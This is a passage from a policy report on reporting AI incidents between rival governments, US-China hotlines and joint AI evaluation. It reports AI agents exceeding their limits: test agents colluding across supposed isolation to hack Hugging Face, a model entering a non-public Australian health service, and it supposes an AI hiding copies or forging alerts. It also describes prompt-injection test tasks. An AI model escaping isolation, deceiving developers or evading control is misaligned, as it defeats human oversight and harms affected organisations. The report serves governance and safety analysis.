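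They also discarded the targeting case, the most severe of the ten incidents, citing a military exclusion, although they describe their framework as having none. A suggested remedy is to refer such cases to defence and security bodies. Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might well have judged them differently.

The exercise revealed four causes of under-detection:

- Some rules wait for confirmed harm, which may come too late or happen where the developer can't see it.
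- Some assess each incident alone and miss harms that build up across many events.
- Some use legal terms that nobody can test in a hurry. An engineer can hardly decide overnight whether a model has infringed European obligations protecting fundamental rights.
- Most look for a distinct event, although some harms are a continuing condition. The distress among ChatGPT users had no obvious starting point, so a trigger would need an agreed normal level and a limit on departures from it.

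Better triggers alone won't solve these problems, because triggers depend on shared definitions and on data that companies currently keep to themselves. Waiting for confirmed harm is the most serious of the four problems for reports between rival governments. Both rivals would want to know about a stolen model or an agent nobody can stop, but they are unlikely to begin by exchanging statistics on users' mental health.

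### Why misuse and loss of control need different handling

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at fault | Mainly the attacker, though safeguards may have been weak | Mainly the developer or operator |
| Who can see it | The developer sees the requests, and victims or police see the attack | Often only the developer, if its monitoring works |
| What a report gives away | Intelligence about the suspect and the method | Security failures and the abilities of unreleased models |
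| Why waiting for harm fails | The harm happens later, out of the developer's sight | By then, nobody may be able to regain control |

A company that catches someone misusing its AI can present itself as vigilant, as Anthropic could after detecting and disrupting the espionage campaign in the test. If it loses control of its own agents, however, it has to admit a failure, possibly to the officials who will decide whether to punish it.

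Rival governments may find it easier to agree on reporting loss of control than misuse, even though companies find loss of control harder to disclose. Three of the five incidents that escalated were operations attributed to the Russian or Chinese state. Telling Beijing about the espionage campaign would have meant accusing it, and no government will report its own spying. A government can report an escaped agent without accusing anyone abroad, and the report may show that an apparent attack was an accident.

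Waiting for confirmed harm before reporting an incident fails whether alignment is easy or hard, because whoever notices the danger usually doesn't see the resulting damage. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer whose model weights have been stolen is unlikely to learn what the thief does with them. If the law requires confirmed harm, the report will typically arrive too late for anyone to intervene.

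### What existing rules require, and how fast

Governments have no binding rule yet for when to report AI incidents to each other. The closest AI rules require companies to report to public authorities. Older agreements on disease and nuclear accidents do require governments to report internationally.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to national authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
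| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Participating company to the EU's AI Office | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as stolen weights | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Stolen weights or loss of control that kills or injures someone, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
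| International Health Regulations | Government to the World Health Organization | Certain diseases always; other events that may become an international emergency | 24 hours after an assessment that can take 48 |
| 1986 nuclear accident notification convention | Government to affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith" |

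SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only the deception clause applies before any harm has occurred. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

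Under the timetable in force in April 2026, the EU AI Act's incident-reporting rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August, although the European Commission had proposed postponing many high-risk obligations. Those rules exclude general-purpose models from the main reporting duty. The most powerful general-purpose models come under a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and companies can follow the voluntary Code of Practice as one way of meeting it. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires companies to report near misses as such.

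The older agreements require reports much earlier. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, however mild it looks and even if health officials have not confirmed the cause. They must also report a nuclear accident that may send significant radiation across a border. Both agreements remain in force, though the United States rejected the amendments to the health regulations that took effect in September 2025. The nuclear convention makes reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, a gap much like the AI Act's exemption for military systems.

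AI incidents can spread faster than disease or fallout, yet the AI rules allow more time to report them. A Californian developer with 15 days to report could leave the US government, and therefore any foreign government, uninformed for two weeks. Ortega proposes that developers tell the government immediately, and within 24 hours at most. An international deadline can't be much shorter than the domestic one it depends on, so governments that want quick warnings from each other first have to require quick reports from their own companies.

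### What the message contains and what stays secret

OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. These help compare cases later, but they are a lot to complete in the first few hours. The nuclear convention requires less information: the time, place and nature of the accident, its known or assumed cause, how it may develop, what radioactive material has escaped, and what protective measures the government is taking. The government has to send only the information it has and then keep updating it.

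A first AI notice could follow the same pattern. It would give the time of discovery, the general type of system, whether anyone can stop it, which foreign networks it may have reached, and what defenders should look for. It wouldn't need to include the model's weights, its training methods or full instructions for exploiting a flaw. A later report could explain the cause once it is safe to share.

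Some secrecy is necessary, but confidentiality can easily become an excuse for withholding information. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that officials identify the specific risk that justifies secrecy and review the decision later. If an incident may involve another country, they should use an existing technical channel before publicly blaming anyone. SB 53 already exempts companies' incident reports from release under California's public-records law. This encourages companies to report candidly, but it doesn't determine what the US government may share with the Chinese government.

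Governments can also exchange useful information before anything goes wrong. Mengesha proposes a register in which AI companies, cloud providers and public agencies file plans of the form "if this happens, we will do that". A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans and test them in exercises. Mengesha designed the register for many kinds of organisation, but two governments could exchange a short version of it without revealing anything about their models.

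### Applying the criteria to the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and roughly 700 took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

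AI plainly caused the incident, and the framework covers a company's internal tests. Immediate escalation therefore depends on whether OpenAI lacked a confirmed ability to intervene, correct or shut down its agents. OpenAI could presumably have switched them off once it knew what was happening, and by the reasoning applied to the coding agent, that would be enough to avoid immediate escalation. But a developer can hardly confirm its control over agents that are cooperating without its permission, so on this stricter reading the break-in escalates immediately.

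If officials choose the lenient reading, they would next look for a pattern. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes to May, but the 30-day limit for a shared technical cause would exclude those unless related incidents had continued in between. The intrusion into one company probably falls short of level 4 harm. Hugging Face has users in many countries, though, and confirmed harm to some users abroad would still lead to escalation. Without such confirmation, the near-miss criterion would most likely lead to an alert, because similar agents could do far more damage and other developers run similar tests.

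So an attack on another company by hundreds of agents could be handled the same way as one agent's insulting blog post. Governments could prevent this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. An incident would escalate unless the developer could show within, say, a day that it had stopped every agent and closed the route they used.

SB 53 is even less clear. Its loss-of-control clause applies only if someone is killed or injured. Its deception clause might cover agents that got around their isolation, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking skill was designed to elicit an escape.

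California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. The state claims that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and now considers it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It wants court-ordered changes (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A lawsuit may improve security, but it also gives other developers a reason to reveal as little as possible about their own accidents. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping safety investigations separate from proceedings that assign blame. An AI agreement could likewise forbid governments to use a company's promptly filed incident report as evidence against it, while still letting them sue on other evidence.

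### Whether reporting pays off if alignment is easy or hard

If alignment is easy, governments will have few escaped agents to report, and most of the benefit will come from warnings about misuse. Stolen weights or AI help with a biological weapon could threaten every country, including one that would otherwise not have reported the incident. The main risks of reporting are leaked secrets and false alarms. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules. A short list of triggers and a brief first notice would keep both risks low, but a government that cares most about staying ahead might still find them too high, so reporting is better described as low-regret than no-regret.

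Reporting is probably most valuable if alignment is moderately difficult. Failures would then be common enough to learn from but still fixable, so a warning from one country could lead developers in another to close the same gap before their own agents found it.

If alignment is hard, knowing about one accident may not help anyone prevent the next, but the reports could still show governments how hard the problem is. If AI systems repeatedly escaped at different companies in different countries, despite serious attempts to stop them, that would be strong evidence that a binding limit is needed. Rival governments would find this evidence more convincing if some of it came from their own developers.

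A year without reports could also give false reassurance, because it could mean that systems are safe, that monitoring is poor or that a government is concealing something. Governments could make such a year easier to interpret by regularly telling each other, even when they have no incidents to report, how many frontier systems their developers monitored and how those developers looked for problems.

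## Setting up alert channels and crisis hotlines between rival states

A government that decides to report an AI incident needs somebody in the other capital to receive the message, believe it and pass it to people who can act. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with only minutes to judge the other government's role. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that the 2022 statement of American nuclear policy leaves room for a nuclear response to very serious non-nuclear attacks, which may include cyberattacks. Hacking by an escaped AI agent could therefore, in principle, set off a nuclear crisis.

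### Alert channels and hotlines

| | Alert channel | Crisis hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Who talks | Duty officers in technical offices | Leaders, ministers or military commanders |
| Typical message | An agent from our country is attacking these networks | We did not order this attack, and we are stopping it |
| How often | Weekly or even daily | A few times a decade |
| Main weakness | The message may not reach anyone with power to decide | Answering is a political decision |

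In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up alert channels and a crisis hotline for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data, an existing link for nuclear notices would carry urgent questions about attacks, and a direct line would connect a White House official with a senior official at Russia's Security Council. AI probably needs a similar division between technical alerts and crisis talks, because presidents who received every alert would soon ignore them, and technical staff can't make commitments about military action.

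### Lines that worked and lines that didn't

Washington and Moscow learned during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 that slow communication was dangerous. American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long settlement offer from Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent telegrams home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders speaking through interpreters under stress could easily misunderstand each other.

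Leaders first used the link in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet forces could have thought the planes were joining the war, so President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where they were going and why. An AI hotline would be meant for messages much like this one.

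The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with smaller dangers, as American and Soviet warships had been harassing and sometimes colliding with one another. It banned mock attacks, gave captains signals for announcing their manoeuvres, and had the navies exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés. Officers from both navies also met regularly to review incidents, and serious ones became much rarer.

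The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987, handle routine traffic. Al-Sayed describes a secure, round-the-clock link that carries short messages in fixed formats, mainly arms control notices. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Because of this routine work, the staff and equipment were already in place in October 2016, when the Obama administration wanted to send Moscow an urgent warning about election interference.

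Crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has a poorer record. Their presidents have had a direct line since 1998. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American plane to make an emergency landing on Hainan island. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours calling Chinese officials who didn't answer. The two defence ministries set up their own line in 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister.

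Some calls do get through. In October 2020, intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, so General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, phoned the Chinese general Li Zuocheng and told him that none was coming.

Moscow answered hotline messages more reliably than Beijing has, and better equipment doesn't explain the difference. Operators in Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, so somebody was always at the machine, and taking a message didn't commit anyone to anything. Chinese officials are usually said to be unable to speak for their government in a crisis until its leaders have settled on a position, but the other side most wants to talk before then. Beijing has also suspended military contacts to show displeasure, as it did after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Some Chinese strategists object on principle that hotlines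 make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast. This objection applies less to AI accidents, which could start in either country.

The US-Soviet record may make hotlines look better than they are, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments into wanting one. Even a working hotline doesn't help if a government is too embarrassed to use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India reportedly didn't use it to warn Pakistan, and publicly admitted the mistake only two days later. A government whose leading AI company has just lost control of its AI agents would face the same temptation to stay silent.

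### Choices in building an AI channel

Governments sent nuclear notices about missiles they owned, but companies own the most advanced AI. Al-Sayed notes that some recent break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. Each end of an AI channel would therefore need round-the-clock staff who understand AI agents, a contact at every major developer, and a legal right to an answer from those developers. Duty officers should also be able to send a first alert without asking a minister, or the delays of 2001 would recur.

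Al-Sayed slightly overstates the case in considering a channel pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. A government that detects an attack on its own networks could still use the channel to ask about it, though the officials it asked would often know less than it did.

Each side also has to know that a message is genuine. In November 2008, during the Mumbai terrorist attacks, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Voice cloning now makes such a hoax much easier. The 1963 link used one-time tapes of random keys, which each country produced and delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. A channel for AI incidents could use written messages, keys hand-carried by diplomats, and a second route for confirming anything alarming. Its equipment should stay off any network that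 an escaped AI agent might have entered.

On the 1963 link, the Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and each side translated what it received. This kept senders from making mistakes in a foreign language, but translation took time. Fixed formats are quicker because an officer fills in boxes with the few facts a first notice needs, and the recipient sees the same boxes in their own language. The two governments have to agree beforehand on what each box means.

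States should separate the duty to acknowledge an alert from any duty to explain it. The receiving officer might have ten minutes to confirm that a person had read the message, without accepting that it was true, and a few hours to send a first factual answer. If no confirmation came, the sender would go straight to the leaders' hotline. Nobody could enforce these deadlines, but a state that stayed silent would be breaking a promise, whereas in 2023 Beijing could present its silence as a justified response to an American offence.

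Test messages show that the equipment works, but not that a warning reaches the right people. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks earlier. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. An AI drill should therefore send a warning from an engineer at an AI developer to a leader in the other capital, preferably outside working hours.

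Authentication proves who sent an alert but doesn't prove that the alert is true. A government could launch a cyberattack deliberately and then blame it on a runaway AI agent. It could exaggerate a danger so that its rival shuts down valuable systems, or send a vague warning to find out what the rival has already noticed. Alerts should therefore include evidence the receiver can check against its own records, such as network addresses, times and samples of the attacking code. The receiver should remain free to do nothing. A sender that calls an attack an accident should still have to stop it, and whether it does so is the best available test of its story.

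### How the United States and China agreed on a channel

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Lonergan recalls in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In September 2026 experts proposed measures including a red line around nuclear systems, human control over major cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

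The American government's proposal was narrower. On 20 September, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American negotiators excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Excluding the controls meant Washington had to concede less, but gave Beijing less reason to want the channel. China did not accept at once, and Xinhua's first account of the talks did not mention the proposal.

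Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The AI talks began as part of the trade talks, so a collapse in trade relations could end both.

American leaders sent mixed signals that week. On 23 September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for ways to share news of AI incidents. Amodei wanted small agreements first, then ways to verify them, and only then a global alert system. The next day Donald Trump posted about AI: "I want to leave it exactly where it is." Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted such statements with what Trump's Treasury secretary was proposing in private.

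The US-China agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit. The White House announced it on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which agree on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

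The United States and China also differ over what to call the technology. The White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text calls it AI, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The disagreement is harmless in a press release, but officers using a hotline during a crisis will need common definitions.

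China's foreign ministry announced separately that China and the United States would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries now plan both an AI alert channel and better military hotlines, but they haven't explained how a message would get from one to the other.

### What happened in November

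On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing models. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech, in which he confirmed the agreement to set up a direct channel but did not announce its opening.

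A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert. It also reported Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

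Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". The account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting.

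The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise is about how armed forces use AI, so it doesn't help an officer who has just discovered an escaped agent.

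Whether the November dialogue took place depends on whether the leaders' own meeting counts. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promised "next exchange" to mean that meeting, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But the published accounts of Shenzhen describe no separate session in which officials worked on the channel. The safest reading is that the channel has been agreed to but not yet built.

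Lonergan classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, one that is voluntary, limits nobody's AI and has no means of enforcement or verification. The Incidents at Sea agreement also relied mostly on the two navies' willingness to follow it, but it gave captains precise rules and officers a regular meeting to complain about breaches. The AI channel so far has neither, and it connects two governments with a history of not answering.

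### What a call could achieve at each difficulty level

If alignment is easy, people will start most crises. A criminal group in China might use agents to shut down an American port, or a third country might route an attack through Chinese servers to make Beijing look responsible. A hotline lets the accused government deny involvement, hand over records and offer to stop the attackers. The victim may not believe the denial, since governments also deny attacks they ordered, but evidence it can check gives it a reason to wait before retaliating. The benefit may be modest, because existing diplomatic and military lines could carry some of the same messages. A hotline also requires only some staff and secure equipment, and each country would reveal only a little about what it can detect.

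If alignment is moderately hard, agents will sometimes escape and people will usually be able to catch them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though it reported no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the agency had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from the United States and had good reason to suspect spying.

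A warning could also speed up containment. If an American agent had copied itself to rented servers in China, only the Chinese authorities could order the provider to switch them off. Defenders may also need each other's technology. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked the company's attempts to use them in its defence, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

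If alignment is hard, a hotline call helps only while someone can still act on it. An AI system with copies in both countries would survive a shutdown in one, so the two governments would have to disconnect data centres, block stolen accounts and cut off network routes at nearly the same time. An AI that could hide its copies might survive even that. If it could also forge alerts, it might turn the governments against each other, so hand-delivered keys and separate equipment are most valuable when alignment is hard.

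The leaders could also use the hotline to agree that both countries will stop training new models until they understand what has happened. None of the other four measures would let them do that within hours, although each leader would have only the other's word that training had stopped. For any joint shutdown, both governments would need legal powers, rehearsed plans, and people at the data centres who knew which machines to switch off.

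## Building a shared science of AI evaluation

If two leaders agree over a hotline to stop training new models until they understand what has happened, someone has to find out what the existing models can do, and both governments have to believe the results. Companies and governments already run many capability evaluations, but they use different methods, and two institutes testing the same model can get very different scores.

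Most international work on this problem happens in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

### How to build an evaluation

Suppose a government worries that a model could help someone with no security training break into a company's network. The evaluators start by describing the threat: who the attacker is, what they already know, and what the model would have to do for them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first best-practice guide, tells evaluators to define the ability they are measuring before they begin, and to state what the definition leaves out. Some evaluators measure an ability without first describing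 a threat. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists as an open question whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability would lead to harm.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the network's members created tasks for a 2025 test of AI agents. They took questions written for chatbots and changed "how can I do this" to "do this for me". They gave the agents imitation tools that only simulated sending emails or moving money, which made the test safe to run but less realistic.

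Evaluators then have to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task only because the prompt was unclear or because it had too little time to reason, so evaluators try different prompts, tools and settings until performance stops improving. NAAIMES recommends using a few tasks for first experiments, tuning on roughly 70–80% of the tasks, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score. Otherwise the score partly reflects how well the evaluators fitted their prompts to those particular questions. Evaluators also have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on, to measure what an ordinary user could do, or off, to measure what a thief with a stolen copy could do.

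Scoring needs rules for awkward cases. In the 2025 test, an agent that received a malicious request passed only if it refused outright, so doing part of the job counted as a failure. Other agents had a harmless job, but the files they opened contained a hidden malicious instruction. These agents failed if they followed the instruction or refused the job. Because people can't read thousands of transcripts, a second AI model often does the grading, and people check a sample of its decisions.

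The last step, predicting from a score how a model will perform in real use, is the least certain. In the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model could beat people on a well-known set of software repair tasks and still be unable to replace software engineers. A score can also understate what a model can do, because attackers may have better tools and more patience than the evaluators did. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends tests that match the setting where people will use the system.

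The NAAIMES guide covers only tests that a computer can grade, mostly of ability. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, and how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of the detail on testing agents. These gaps include most of what a government worried about loss of control would want to know. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to give agents particular attention next.

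### The joint testing exercises

The network has published three joint exercises.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | For fraud and leaks, one closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed |
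| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine, for fraud and leaks |
| Main question | Can institutes in different countries test one model together? | Do safeguards work outside English? | How safe are agents, and how well can AI models grade them? |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot as a proof of concept that the institutes ran before the network's first meeting.

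*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. An AI model graded the answers, followed by people from the participating institutes.

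Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the results for every language were within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway. An automatic grader can easily miss this, and Vij and colleagues concluded that people still have to check the automatic grades. The results come from a single run per language with few human graders, so they are only indicative.

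The agent exercise used 158 tasks on fraud and data leaks. Kenya wrote ten of them, on scams such as phishing and impersonation. AI models again did the grading, this time two of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a review of all three exercises, points out that these graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, did not take part.

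These exercises make a good practical case for cooperation, because an institute that tests only in English would miss failures that a Kenyan or Japanese colleague could spot. But the members didn't share the work equally. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some other members also ran tests, including the EU's AI Office, one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests on agents (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)). There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, though outsiders can't tell whether they wanted to. Allies may accept this arrangement, but the United States and China would not, because whichever of them didn't run the models would have to take its rival's word for the results.

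Adan and colleagues had found no fourth exercise when they published in November 2026. The main new results of 2026 came from a smaller test by two members.

### What makes two results comparable

In January 2026, South Korea and Singapore reported on a test of whether AI agents leak private data during ordinary office work. Each institute ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on the same three models, using its own computers and software. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the share of runs in which the agent met every safety condition:

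| Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 36% | 14% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 14% | 3% |

The two institutes were friendly and had designed the scenarios together. They ranked the models in the same order, but their scores were far apart. If a treaty had required agents to be fully safe in at least half of all runs, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. The Singapore AI Safety Institute attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software the agents used to access their tools.

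Another problem was that weak agents can look safe. A condition such as "the agent did not email anyone's health records to a third party" isn't tested if the agent never manages to send an email. In Korea's runs, 82% of Model C's safety conditions went untested for this kind of reason. The institutes excluded these from the scores, but a government that counted them as passes could report a high safety score for an agent that can't do its tasks.

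ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI safety institute wrote for the network, sets out what a reader needs in order to interpret a score:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents;
- the tasks, the scoring method and the reasons for choosing them;
- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the statistical uncertainty and other limitations;
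- any ties between the evaluator and the developer.

In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, the range of scores one might expect on similar questions. A rival that scores 87 may not be better, so a government that announced a lead on this basis could be reporting a difference due to chance.

Tests can be comparable without being identical. NAAIMES wants everyone to grade answers the same way but allows different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one may hold another back. Rival governments might be tempted to exploit this freedom. A government testing its own country's model could make a half-hearted attempt at elicitation and truthfully report that the model did nothing dangerous. A detailed log of what the evaluators tried would help, but proving that they ran the reported test is a task for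 verification research.

### What is risky to share

A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain questions and correct answers about making one. Records of successful jailbreaks are instructions for misusing the model. Elicitation methods are a less obvious risk. The prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance in a test also make it more useful outside the test. If an institute explains how it got a high hacking score, a rival can use the same methods to get better hacking performance from the rival's own models.

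ISED recommends openness by default, but with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer who has to fix the problem. For dangerous subjects, evaluators can describe how they wrote and checked the questions without releasing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes a similar division for biology in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*: public, trusted experts only, and private. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

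All three proposals rely on a middle circle of trusted institutions, and the United States and China don't have one. Today they could exchange roughly what evaluators could publish, plus a little more about how to run tests safely. That would still be useful, because they could agree on scoring rules, report formats and statistics, and each could write its own secret questions to a common specification. They could also repeat the Korean-Singaporean experiment with harmless tasks and models that anyone can download. If the two institutes got different scores, they could look for the reason without either revealing anything about its country's best systems.

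Containment would be another good early subject. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a cybersecurity test, so badly run evaluations can cause the kind of incident the hotline is meant to help explain. Advice on isolating agents during a test reveals little about how capable they are.

### The Singapore Consensus and the US-China exchange

Chinese and Western researchers already agree on much of what needs studying. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to a revised version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and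 ByteDance.

The document divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. It argues that rivals can often cooperate on assessing risks at "little to no competitive cost", much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for customers. Its first example is risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer has to act. The argument seems right for thresholds and statistics, but much less so for elicitation. The document itself makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

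The consensus is among scientists and doesn't commit any government. China's contributors include staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The document lists nobody as affiliated with CAISI, the American government's evaluation centre. But CAISI remains active among allies. It hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and promised to keep promoting American interests and rigorous measurement in the network (CAISI (2026)).

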